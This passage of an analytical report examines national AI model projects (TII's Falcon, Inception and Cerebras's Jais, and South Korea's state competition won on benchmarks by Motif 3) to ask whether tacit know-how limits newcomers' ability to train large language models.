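| HumanEval | 48.1 | 35.4 | 67.0 |

Falcon-180B is usually described as falling between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on the first four tests it did. On MMLU, the broadest of them, it barely beat GPT-3.5, and in coding it was well behind GPT-3.5, probably in large part because code made up only 3% of its training text. Meta's Llama 2, trained with less than a quarter of Falcon's compute, scored 68.9 on MMLU.

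The claim that Falcon-180B is among the world's top three models rests mainly on a comparison with Google's PaLM 2 Large. Falcon-180B averaged 77.1 across a set of language tasks against PaLM 2 Large's 77.5, although it was far behind on ANLI, a difficult test of inference. Small changes in test method can affect scores by more than gaps like these. Listing the possible answers in the question raised Falcon-180B's score on ARC Challenge from 63.7 to 83.5. The developers tried to match their rivals' methods, but they were evaluating their own model, and they did not compare it with Anthropic's Claude. It is safer to describe Falcon-180B as roughly as good as GPT-3.5, and worse at code.

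Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4 used four to five times as much training compute as Falcon-180B. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher on MMLU, and compute would account for nine or ten of those points if the relationship between compute and scores that Mertens and colleagues estimated for the harder MMLU-Pro also applied to MMLU. This estimate is rough because the tests differ and OpenAI has not confirmed the leak. Data or skill could explain the remaining points.

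Even on the modest reading, Falcon counts against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge thesis. A group that had apparently never worked at a frontier laboratory kept a cluster of 4,096 rented chips running and produced a model in the range of GPT-3.5. But the group already had experience from BLOOM and Noor, so Falcon shows that a state could hire enough know-how to reach that level in 2023. It is little evidence of what a team could do starting from papers alone.

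### After the engineers left

In the summer of 2023 several of the LightOn group moved to Hugging Face's Amsterdam office, and that autumn they left to found Adaptive ML. French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week* lists six founders. Five, including Launay, Hesslow and Pannier, had met at LightOn and then worked on Falcon. The sixth was Cruchant, the AWS engineer thanked in the Falcon paper. By then TII had lost both Gigatron authors and everyone it credited with running the pretraining.

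This is close to a natural experiment, in which events remove one factor and leave the others mostly unchanged. If TII's ability had depended on those few people, its later models should have been worse relative to the compute used to train them, or it should have stopped attempting large training runs.

The later models were much smaller than Falcon-180B. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) introduced a model with 11 billion parameters and a version that also accepts images. Falcon 3 followed at the end of 2024 with at most 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1 in 2025 with at most 34 billion. Falcon-H1R, a 2026 version trained to reason through problems, has 7 billion. CNAS's judgement that every sovereign model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier applies to these models too.

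However, small size is poor evidence that TII forgot how to train models. Falcon-H1 has an unusual design, which *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examines in the model's smallest version. Each block runs attention and a state-space component side by side. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so it needs much more computation for long texts. The state-space component carries forward a running summary of fixed size. In 2023 the original team had declined to try state-space models because few people had shown that they worked at scale. Its successors took that risk. *Hymba* (2024) had already described a hybrid of this general kind for small models, but a team that could only repeat its predecessors' recipe would not have built Falcon-H1.

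A change of aim seems to explain TII's move to smaller models better than the LightOn engineers' departure does. Falcon-180B typically needs a dedicated machine with eight expensive chips, while Falcon-7B runs on a laptop. Before they left, the engineers had predicted in the RefinedWeb paper that developers would increasingly train models past the length set by the Chinchilla rule, because smaller models are cheaper to use. TII would have had good reason to build smaller models even if all the engineers had stayed.

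TII's sponsors can also count the smaller models as a success. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, ranked Falcon-H1 first in its 2026 global index of sovereign language models. udn's *Sovereign AI 發展進入新階段 模型競爭延伸至 AI 基礎建設*, a Taiwanese news report, says Counterpoint considers government support, local-language support and actual deployment as well as the model's capability. A model can therefore rank first without being the most capable, and the ranking doesn't measure distance from the frontier. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*, the same index includes Russia's GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest Falcon-H1.

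Limited compute is harder to assess. From late 2023, American export rules made it more difficult to ship advanced chips to the UAE, but TII had trained Falcon-180B on rented chips, and the rules did not then forbid renting. A smaller model can also take just as much compute to train. A model with 34 billion parameters would use as much as Falcon-180B if it trained on about 18.5 trillion tokens. Because TII switched to small models, it is unclear whether it could still train an enormous one. It kept enough skill to train good-sized models from scratch, and it continued to look for expertise abroad. Mila (2025), Quebec's AI institute, announced a research partnership with TII that November.

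The departing engineers did not build a bigger Falcon elsewhere either. Kahn (2024), in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million*, reported that their startup, Adaptive, had nine employees and would sell tools for adapting other developers' models. Its first funding round of $20 million was about what the chips for one Falcon-180B training run would have cost.

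## Jais and the vendors that bring training know-how

TII hired engineers and then lost them. Inception, another Abu Dhabi developer and part of the state-owned technology group G42, got much of its know-how from Cerebras, a Californian chip maker. In August 2023 Inception released Jais, a model for Arabic and English that it built with Cerebras and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi. Cerebras built and supplied the computer, along with its software and some of the people who used them.

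Vendors now help many governments in this way. People who think tacit knowledge is a barrier to frontier AI can cite this help as evidence because the newcomers needed it, while sceptics can reply that the newcomers were able to get it.

### How the partners built Jais

*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists 31 authors, of whom 14 worked at MBZUAI, ten at Inception and seven at Cerebras. Unlike the Falcon team, they did not record who did which job. But four of the Cerebras authors had just trained Cerebras-GPT, a series of open models with up to 13 billion parameters that the company released in March 2023. Jais also has 13 billion parameters, follows the same general design and was trained on the same kind of machine. The project therefore had the kind of help Collins's laser builders had needed, from people who had already built something similar.

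Jais trained on 16 machines in Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras built with G42. Each machine has one processor made from a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. A central store holds the model and sends it to the machines layer by layer. Every machine receives the same layer and applies it to different text. The network adds up the resulting corrections and returns them to the store, which updates the model. Nobody has to work out how to divide the model among chips, as the BLOOM and Falcon teams had to.

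The team chose its main settings with a published method called maximal update parametrization. Its formulas adjust each layer's step size and starting values to the layer's width, so that settings tuned on a small model also work on a large one. Sahu and colleagues tested settings on a model with about 40 million parameters and transferred the best to a model 20 times as wide and over 300 times as large. A formula therefore set the large model's starting values, a setting that BigScience had got wrong in its 104-billion-parameter trial. G42 describes using the same approach for a later 30-billion-parameter version of Jais.

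Choosing the training text took more experimentation. The team gathered 55 billion tokens of Arabic from web pages, news, books and United Nations documents, then machine-translated English encyclopedia articles and books to bring the total to 72 billion. Sahu and colleagues judged this enough for a model of six or seven billion parameters. To train a larger one, they repeated the Arabic text 1.6 times to get 116 billion tokens, and added 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code.

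The Jais developers chose a mixture of two English tokens for every Arabic one after training models of several sizes on different mixtures and measuring how well each predicted unseen Arabic text. Adding English made models with 590 million and 1.3 billion parameters worse at Arabic, but it made models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion better. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture beat one with 30 billion parameters trained on Arabic alone. A team that could run only the small trials would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Some of what looks like experience may therefore come from having enough compute to run trials at a realistic size.

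### How good the first Jais was

Sahu and colleagues tested each model, without giving it worked examples, on multiple-choice questions about knowledge, common sense, misinformation and bias, then averaged its accuracy across the tests. The models marked "tuned" were trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 33.6% | 36.6% |
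| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 35.9% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 38.1% | 55.0% |
| Llama 2-chat (tuned) | 13 billion | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| mT0-xxl (tuned) | 13 billion | 40.9% | 50.1% |
| BLOOMZ (tuned) | 7.1 billion | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| Jais | 13 billion | 46.5% | 53.9% |
| Jais-chat (tuned) | 13 billion | 48.4% | 57.3% |

In Arabic, Jais-chat beat every other model in the comparison. The margin may be slightly inflated, because the developers translated most of the Arabic tests with the same in-house system that produced some of the training text.

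In English, Jais-chat almost matched Llama 2-chat, which the developers considered impressive because Llama 2 had trained on two trillion tokens. But a version of BLOOMZ with about half as many parameters did just as well, so these tests did not separate strong models from weaker ones well. Among the untuned models, which make a cleaner comparison, Jais trailed Llama 2 by 1.1 points and Falcon-7B by 0.8. Llama 2 used about five times as much training compute, so the small gap doesn't suggest that the Jais team wasted much of its own.

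The developers also used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 open-ended questions in Arabic. On average, Jais-chat scored about one point out of ten below ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. It came close to both in writing but did much worse in mathematics and coding.

Training Jais took about 3.1 × 10²² operations (6 × 13 billion parameters × 395 billion tokens). BLOOM took nearly 13 times as many, and Falcon-180B over 120 times as many. Jais is useful mainly as an example of how much of the work a vendor can take over, because a run this small cannot show whether the partners could have trained a frontier model.

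### Staff, software, recipes and managed clusters

A vendor can lend staff, build good practice into its software, publish recipes and datasets, or run a cluster so that the customer rarely has to deal with broken hardware.

Lending staff is probably the best way to pass on unwritten know-how. Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, is a recent example. According to CNAS, the Chinese company 01.AI gave the project "direct technical support", and the model reportedly builds on a proprietary Chinese one. If so, much of 01.AI's skill came to Kazakhstan built into the starting model. AlemLLM would then be evidence that Kazakhstan could obtain a model, but not that its engineers had learned to pretrain one.

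A vendor can pass on skill through software without having to explain it, as with Condor Galaxy's method of sending out layers. NVIDIA's NeMo, a toolkit for training and adapting models, also includes tested ways to divide a model among chips and save copies of it. But the customer depends on the vendor's defaults, which suit the cases the vendor had in mind. BigScience, for example, took its unsuitable starting values from NVIDIA's code.

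Vendors also publish recipes, and they have a better reason to than frontier developers, because they sell more machines when more people can train models. NVIDIA releases its Nemotron models along with much of their training data and accounts of how it made them. Cerebras publishes research on training methods, some of which went into the second generation of Jais. The first Jais lowered its learning rate, the size of each adjustment, to a tenth of the peak by the end of training. *Jais 2* (2026) lowered it to zero, following a 2025 paper in which Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras found that this worked significantly better. Rivals can read the same paper, so this part of the vendor's know-how is no longer tacit or private.

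Falcon's engineers rented machines from Amazon but still had to write their own tests for chips that silently corrupted calculations. Late in 2023 Amazon began selling SageMaker HyperPod, a service that detects failed machines, replaces them and restarts training from a saved copy. On a very large cluster, where chips fail often, this could make up for a good deal of inexperience. Amazon's engineers also helped with Falcon and later supported teams in GENIAC, Japan's state compute programme.

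### What vendors' market share leaves out

NVIDIA supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the index behind *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which has data up to June 2026. An earlier edition put the share at 52%, as quoted in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). The fall may partly reflect newer projects that have not yet disclosed their chips. Neither edition covers the United States or China. *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026) reports a much higher share, 92%, in an index of language models from the consultancy Counterpoint.

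These figures measure dependence on NVIDIA's products, which is a poor guide to how much customers learn from the company. NVIDIA's engineers answered BigScience's questions at length, but a government that buys the same chips through a server maker may never speak to its engineers. The 45% figure also includes data centres and computing services that may never host a large training run.

A deal in India raises a similar question about what buyers learn. Joshi reports that G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras agreed in February 2026 to install a supercomputer there, and formalised the agreement in May, when India's prime minister visited Abu Dhabi. The machine should perform 8 exaflops, or eight billion billion operations per second. It will have Emirati funding and American chips, and its data will be subject to Indian rules.

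G42 began as Cerebras's customer and is now helping it supply a machine to India. Its subsidiary Inception has also built a Hindi model, Nanda, and a Kazakh one, Sherkala (Middle East AI News, *Inception, Cerebras and MBZUAI release Jais 2 Arabic LLM*). Some know-how has evidently reached Abu Dhabi, or Inception would have little to offer other countries. But both models adapt Meta's Llama, which takes less skill than pretraining from scratch, and G42 still relies on Cerebras for the Indian machine. The agreement also doesn't show that anyone in India will be able to train a large model on that machine.

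### Buying help and needing it

If a state can buy all the help it needs, tacit knowledge is just another expense. A lack of it may stop poor countries and those under sanctions, but it won't stop a rich country that suppliers are willing to serve. Jais is evidence for this view at the scale of 13 billion parameters.

However, vendors can only sell what they know. The largest Cerebras-GPT model was the same size as Jais, so Cerebras was helping Inception train at a scale Cerebras had already reached. NVIDIA's engineers have seen far larger runs, since most frontier developers use NVIDIA chips, but those developers have good reason to hide their best methods from a supplier that also works with their rivals. Cases like Jais are therefore stronger evidence that newcomers who buy help can reach a fixed level of capability than that they can keep up as the frontier advances.

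Taking a vendor's help also doesn't prove that a barrier exists, since a customer may take it simply because it comes with the machine. Inception needed Cerebras's engineers partly because it had chosen Cerebras's unusual hardware, which few outsiders had used. With NVIDIA chips, it could have started from the public software that BigScience had used and hired from a much larger pool of people who knew it. Some of the know-how that Cerebras supplied was therefore about its own products, and needing help with those doesn't show that language models are hard to train in general.

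A better test would give two inexperienced teams the same machine, data and budget, and lend the vendor's engineers to only one. The gap between the resulting models would show how much the engineers' know-how helped. National projects have not provided this comparison, so vendors' frequent involvement is weak evidence for either side.

### Cerebras stayed for the second model

Falcon gave some indication of what a state keeps when its hired experts leave. Jais can't provide similar evidence yet because Cerebras is still involved. Cerebras developed Jais 2 with the same two partners, and nearly all the training ran on Condor Galaxy machines, up to 64 at a time. Natalia Vassilieva, who was among the Cerebras authors in 2023, is one of four leaders named in the list of contributors.

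The larger version of the new model has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it from scratch on about 2.2 trillion tokens, 28% of them Arabic. That implies roughly 9.4 × 10²³ training operations, about 30 times as many as for the first Jais and a quarter as many as for Falcon-180B.

In its developers' tests, Jais 2 scored 79.8% on ArabicMMLU, a test of school and university subjects in Arabic, compared with 73.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 73.1% for Meta's Llama 3.1-70B. On the English MMLU, Jais 2 scored 75.5%, Llama 80.7% and Qwen 82.8%. Both of the other models date from 2024, so Jais 2 was well behind the frontier in English. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, using nearly seven times as much compute as Jais 2. If the relationship that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro holds here, that much extra compute would add about ten points, twice the actual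 gap between Jais 2 and Llama. There is therefore little reason to attribute the gap to missing know-how. The Jais team worked later than Meta's and could use newer methods, so this doesn't show that it was more skilled.

The partners also learned something from practice that Cerebras had apparently not known in 2023. AdamW, a common training procedure, adjusts each parameter by an amount proportional to m / (√v + ε), where m is a running average of the corrections computed from the training text and √v measures their typical size. Dividing by √v lets layers with small corrections learn about as fast as the others. The constant ε is there only to prevent division by zero, so it should be tiny. An ε as large as √v halves the adjustment.

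The first Jais set ε to 10⁻⁹. While preparing Jais 2, the team found that the corrections in some layers were so small that an ε of this size interfered with them, so it cut ε to 10⁻¹⁵. The first Jais may have had the same problem without anyone noticing. A formula had supplied good values for the other settings, but the team discovered this problem only by looking inside its own training runs. *Jais 2* gives the new value and the reason for it, so other newcomers can now use both.

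If Cerebras left, Inception and MBZUAI would keep the trained models, the Arabic corpus, the results of 56 experiments on data mixtures and a detailed list of settings. They would lose the engineers who know Condor Galaxy best and, before long, the updates and repairs that keep it useful. To move to ordinary chips, the team would have to learn to divide a large model among them, which it did not have to do on Condor Galaxy. Somebody on the project can already use NVIDIA chips, because the last stage of post-training ran on them, but that stage is a much smaller job than pretraining. MBZUAI's separate K2 series, which includes the reasoning model K2 Think, is better evidence of what the university can do without Cerebras's help in training.

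## South Korea's state competition and Motif 3

In 2025 the South Korean government asked five domestic groups to each train a large language model from scratch, with chips and text that the state helped to supply. It planned to rank the results every six months and drop the weakest. Because the groups worked at the same time under the same rules, their models are easier to compare than models from different countries. By August 2026 Motif 3 ranked highest among them on the main international index, but the judges eliminated its developer, Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff that had joined late.

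### How the competition worked

Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) describe the competition in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The government announced the competition in June 2025, and fifteen consortia applied. That August it chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to reduce them to two by the end of 2026 and give the eliminated consortia's resources to the remaining two. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT came out.

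For the opening round, the government rented computing power from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams, equivalent to about 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. It spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to share, mostly books, news and broadcasts from Korean companies. Each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data. The whole programme had a budget of roughly $350 million.

The government also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, and only Upstage accepted. This is a weak sign that the other four did not feel held back by missing know-how. They may instead have declined because the money would pay for only a few senior people, or because the right people did not want to move to Seoul.

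The programme originally aimed to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The science ministry revises its targets every six months to keep pace with the field.

### Naver's borrowed encoders

NC AI finished last in the first round, in January 2026, and was eliminated as planned. The ministry then also removed Naver, because its model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into numbers a language model can process. According to Kan and colleagues, the government had not made clear what the teams could borrow. It decided only after they had submitted their models that a team could copy a foreign design but had to train every component itself. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the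 ministry refused to readmit it.

The rule was hard on Naver, but it makes the surviving models more useful as evidence. The teams could use any published work, but they could not start from another developer's trained network the way Inception did when it adapted Llama for Hindi and Kazakh. They could still train on text generated by stronger foreign models, and at least two teams did.

To fill the gap, the ministry held an extra contest. Motif narrowly beat another start-up, Trillion Labs, according to the news site DigitalToday. Motif received 768 NVIDIA B200 chips, 1.75 billion won (a little over $1 million) for its own datasets and 10 billion won for shared data. It had from February to July 2026 to build its model, while the other three teams had from January to June.

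### The scores in August 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of skills including science knowledge, coding and office work. The ministry commissioned the evaluation. *Motif3 Ranks No. 1 in Global AI Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) gives the results on version 4.1.1 of the index.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 47 |
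| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 |

The best foreign score at the time was 63, for Anthropic's Claude Opus, and Motif 3 reached about 75% of that. Money Today reported that meeting the original goal required a score of 57, although 95% of 63 is almost 60. All four teams fell at least ten points short of either figure.

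The gaps among the Korean teams are more informative than the gap to Claude. A.X K2 used about 1.7 times as much training compute as Motif 3 but scored 12 points lower, so SK Telecom did not trail Motif for lack of compute. The difference came from the choice of data, the design or the post-training, all of which depend partly on skill. But one model from each team is weak evidence, and Motif may not be able to repeat its lead.

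Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China. It scored higher than Nemotron 3 Ultra, from NVIDIA, and Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines. Motif had raised $17 million, compared with the $2 billion Thinking Machines had raised in its first funding round.

### Why the judges eliminated Motif

The index counted for only 25 of 100 points. After Motif asked for the details, the ministry published the full results, which Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

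| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| State agency's benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Start-up chief executives | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

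Motif scored 4.1 points more than LG on the index but 7.3 points fewer on everything else, mostly because of lower user ratings. Two panels, one of 49 chief executives and one of 185 members of the public, rated each model from 1 to 5. Both gave Motif an average between 2.8 and 2.9, and the other teams averages between 3.6 and 3.9.

Motif objected that the users knew which company had made each model and may have favoured famous names. That could explain part of the gap, but Upstage is also a start-up, and its ratings were close to those of LG and SK Telecom. The chief executives also tried the models on websites that the teams had built, so a clumsy website could have lowered Motif's ratings. The ministry has not published the users' reasons for their ratings.

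The ten experts judged strategy, past achievements and plans, with 15 of their 35 points set aside for wider benefits to the country. A small company would struggle to match LG on those benefits. Kan and colleagues heard that some reviewers also worried that Motif's foreign investors might take its technology abroad. These criteria and concerns have little to do with whether Motif can train a model.

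The result also depended on how the ministry scaled the index scores. It divided the raw scores by four, so Motif's 47.4 out of 100 became 11.9 out of 25, and its lead over LG shrank from more than 16 points to about four. If the ministry had instead given the top scorer all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished with 78.9 points and LG with 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated.

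### How far to trust the index

Kan and colleagues think the ministry misjudged the strongest team. They may be right, but the index isn't a neutral measure of ability either. The state agency's benchmark covered eight areas, including mathematics, Korean and safety. It put all four models within about 4% of each other, with Motif last. Motif did especially well on tests of long tasks using software tools, such as Terminal-Bench, where it scored 74.9.

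Motif had also trained for work of this kind. Its technical report, *Motif 3* (Chung, Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026), describes one specialised version of the model for command-line tasks and another for producing spreadsheets, slides and reports. Both skills count in the index, so this training, though legitimate, could make Motif 3 look stronger on the index than it is in general. In the developers' own comparison with five Chinese models, Motif 3 came within 0.1 points of the best score on Terminal-Bench. It came last on scientific coding and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 83.4 against a best score of 92.9.

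A model's percentage of the frontier score means little on its own, because it can change sharply between versions of the index. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, a Chinese news report, gives scores from version 5.0.2 at the start of December 2026, when A.X K2 had 9 points and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 66. A.X K2 had dropped from 56% of the leader's score to 14% in four months. The leader had changed, but most of the fall probably came from harder tests. Solar Pro 4, a separate Upstage model, fell from 42 points in August, which Kim (2026) reported in *AAII*, to 14 in December.

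A goal of 95% could therefore be within reach or far out of reach, depending on which version the ministry used. Motif 3 was not in the December ranking, so it is unclear whether it would still lead the other Korean models on the new tests.

### What Motif borrowed and what it added

Motif 3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, of which it uses 13.2 billion for each token. Of its 53 layers, 51 each contain 384 small networks called experts. A router in each of these layers picks eight experts for every token, and one more shared expert always runs. Motif trained the model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, with roughly a quarter of the compute used to train Falcon-180B.

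Most of the design came from published work, much of it Chinese.

| Part | Published method | Motif's own addition |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | DeepSeek's latent attention, which compresses the stored keys and values, and differential attention, which subtracts one attention pattern from another to remove noise | Combined the two, with four heads for the signal to every one that estimates noise |
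| Links between layers | DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections | Lowered a multiplier during training |
| Experts | Routing methods from DeepSeek and others | A separately learned activation function for each expert |
| Training procedure | Muon, an alternative to AdamW, and Moonshot's QK-Clip, which limits extreme attention scores | Changed how QK-Clip divides its correction |
| Long texts | Two known ways to split a text among chips | Used a different one for each type of layer |
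| Post-training | GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and NVIDIA's software for running it | Connected its own training code to that software |

In tests on models of about 10 billion parameters, Motif's combined attention reached a given loss with 9.2% fewer tokens than latent attention alone. The gain is useful but not huge. Most of the model's strength probably comes from getting good public methods to work together.

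DeepSeek's researchers published the hyper-connections method at the end of December 2025, and by July 2026 Motif had finished a model that used it. Evidently, a small team outside the leading laboratories could build a method from a recent paper into a large model within about seven months.

In post-training, Motif made seven specialised copies of its model. It trained six with GRPO, in fields such as mathematics and tool use, and the seventh on successful solutions to software problems. It then combined their skills in one general model by distillation. This usually means training one model on another's outputs, but here the general model wrote its own answers and the relevant specialist scored each token. Since the specialists were all versions of Motif 3, this step did not copy another developer's model.

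Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing cost about $15 million at current prices, including experiments. Running 768 chips continuously from February to July comes to 3.3 million chip-hours, so the estimate is about $4.50 per chip-hour. It excludes salaries, data and the cost of Motif's earlier models, but most governments could afford several times $15 million.

### A published setting that failed at scale

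In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes to the next layer. Hyper-connections replace the single total with several parallel ones, four in Motif 3, and let the network learn how strongly each layer's output feeds into each of them. The published method calculates that strength as

h = 2σ(z),

where z is a number that the network computes for each token and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If z is 0, then σ(z) is 0.5 and h is 1, and the output passes on at its normal size. But if z is 2, h is about 1.76, so the output grows by three-quarters.

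A little amplification in one place is harmless, but Motif 3 repeats the step about a hundred times, twice in each of its 53 layers. Chung and colleagues found that at this depth a few internal values grew far larger than the rest. Such outliers can make training unstable. They also reduce precision in the 8-bit number format that Motif used in its experts. Each small block of numbers shares one scale, and a single huge value stretches that scale until the ordinary values in the block lose most of their precision.

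Motif replaced the fixed 2 with a multiplier that fell gradually from 2 to 1 during pretraining. By the end, h could no longer exceed 1, and a z of 2 gave an h of 0.88. Starting at 1 would have been simpler, but every layer with z near 0 would have contributed half its normal output from the beginning. The gradual change kept the published method's behaviour early in training, when it worked, and removed the amplification later.

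This is a clear case of learning by doing. The paper contained the full method, but a team that followed it exactly at this scale still ran into a problem. To solve it, the engineers had to watch the right numbers, connect the outliers to a constant in a formula, and find a remedy that would not disrupt a run in progress. However, they mention no help from DeepSeek, and anyone can now read the fix. Chung and colleagues report no comparison with and without the fix, so its exact benefit is unknown.

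QK-Clip caused a similar problem. It scales down queries and keys when their product, the attention score, grows too large. If a score is 200 and the limit is 100, the usual rule multiplies the query and the key by 0.71 each, which halves the product. In Motif 3, five query heads share each key. In Motif's early tests, repeated corrections shrank the shared key towards zero faster than training could restore it. The team therefore applied more of the correction to the queries. In this example, it would multiply the query by 0.62 and the key by 0.81, which still halves the product.

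Other repairs were more improvised. In a few early layers, the router sometimes sent most tokens to a handful of experts. The engineers copied the router settings from a neighbouring layer that was working properly, and after they had done this several times the problem stopped. They also added a penalty on extreme outputs, which removed the isolated spikes but let values rise gradually across many channels.

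Chung and colleagues also published the warning signs they used. For instance, if the least-used expert in a layer receives under 30% as many tokens as a typical one, it is probably getting too few to train properly. Engineers usually learn thresholds like these from failed runs or colleagues. A newcomer can now look them up, though thresholds that suited Motif 3 may not suit another model.

### Text and experience from elsewhere

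About 70% of Motif 3's pretraining text and most of its fine-tuning examples came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets. NVIDIA had already done much of the filtering that BigScience and the Falcon team did themselves. But Motif 3 outscored NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3 Ultra on the August index, so a model's quality depended on more than good public data.

Chung and colleagues do not name any outside model as a source of training text. But parts of the Nemotron collection are synthetic, and one of the datasets they cite is labeled as distillation, so Motif 3 probably learned indirectly from other developers' models. The team also chose some difficult questions because GPT and Claude models often failed to answer them reliably, which made use of foreign models without copying their answers. It also used unnamed language models to grade some of the specialists' work.

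Motif's history may matter as much as the data. The company split off in February 2025 from Moreh, a Korean maker of software for AI infrastructure, and Moreh joined its consortium for the competition. Much of Motif's original work concerns how to keep chips busy and reduce traffic between them, as one would expect from people with that background. But Chung and colleagues do not credit Moreh with any part of the model, so any contribution it made is a guess.

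The company also practised on smaller models, releasing one with 2.6 billion parameters in June 2025 and another with 12.7 billion later that year. Before Motif 3, it had already developed its version of differential attention, a way to spread Muon's calculations over many chips and a method of changing the data mixture during training. The technical report lists 27 contributors. Neither the report nor Kan and colleagues mention anyone from a frontier laboratory, though they do not describe the engineers' careers.

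### What the other teams learned

If training takes practice, a team's second large model should be better than its first for the same compute. SK Telecom provides a good comparison. It built the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 in about four months and trained it on about 10 trillion tokens (SK Telecom, 2026, *A.X K1 Technical Report*). The model's successor also used 33 billion parameters for each token but only 8.5 trillion training tokens, so it took about 15% less compute. It still scored 32.2 percentage points higher on average across 14 tests (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

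The improvement is large, but practice was only one cause. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) explains that the developers had more than 16 trillion tokens available and chose the most useful half. They also used newer NVIDIA datasets and text from stronger open models than before. Even a team whose skill had not grown would have improved with better public materials.

SK Telecom and Motif also made different decisions about sliding-window attention, which saves a great deal of computing by having most layers compare each token only with recent ones. SK Telecom got promising results from it in small tests for A.X K1, but left it out because it behaved unreliably when the engineers split long texts among many chips. A few months later, Motif used it in three-quarters of its model's layers. Its engineers noticed that, for these layers, each chip needs only the last 128 tokens from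 its neighbour, and wrote a method that sends just those. Motif has released example code, so other teams can copy the method.

Upstage's second model departed further from existing designs than its first. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) explains that the company's first entry kept its arrangement of experts close to "the proven designs" of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) describes a move to a mixture of two kinds of attention. In a test with 10 billion parameters, the new design reached 55% on MMLU after 210 billion tokens, while the old one needed 671 billion. Upstage also gave Solar Open 2 a head start by taking 2.3% of its initial weights from its predecessor. The competition's ban on borrowed networks did not prevent Upstage from reusing its own work.

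LG came last on the index in August but improved fastest afterwards. It released K-EXAONE 2.5 in November after eight more weeks of training. *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the new model was over 70% better across 24 tests. On AutomationBench, which measures how well a model completes office tasks with software, LG's score rose from 16.9 to 74.6. This rapid rise suggests that poor training in tool use, more than failed pretraining, held back the earlier model.

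LG measured these gains itself, and it also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two. 이 points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that the model still trailed the Chinese GLM-5.3 on three of the four agent tests LG published, and that LG had compared it with one of DeepSeek's lighter models. LG explained its August result by saying that it had made its model much bigger, that a jump in scale takes time to master, and that it had gained know-how in the process. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, but LG had just come last on a benchmark and would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

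### The frontier programme

After the August results, the ministry concluded that the competition was too small. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that the government had made companies compete because it had so few chips, and that this could not continue. In October the ministry announced a separate programme to build a frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, ten times the competition's budget. The programme is due to start in March 2027, after parliament votes on the budget and the ministry selects a lead developer, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

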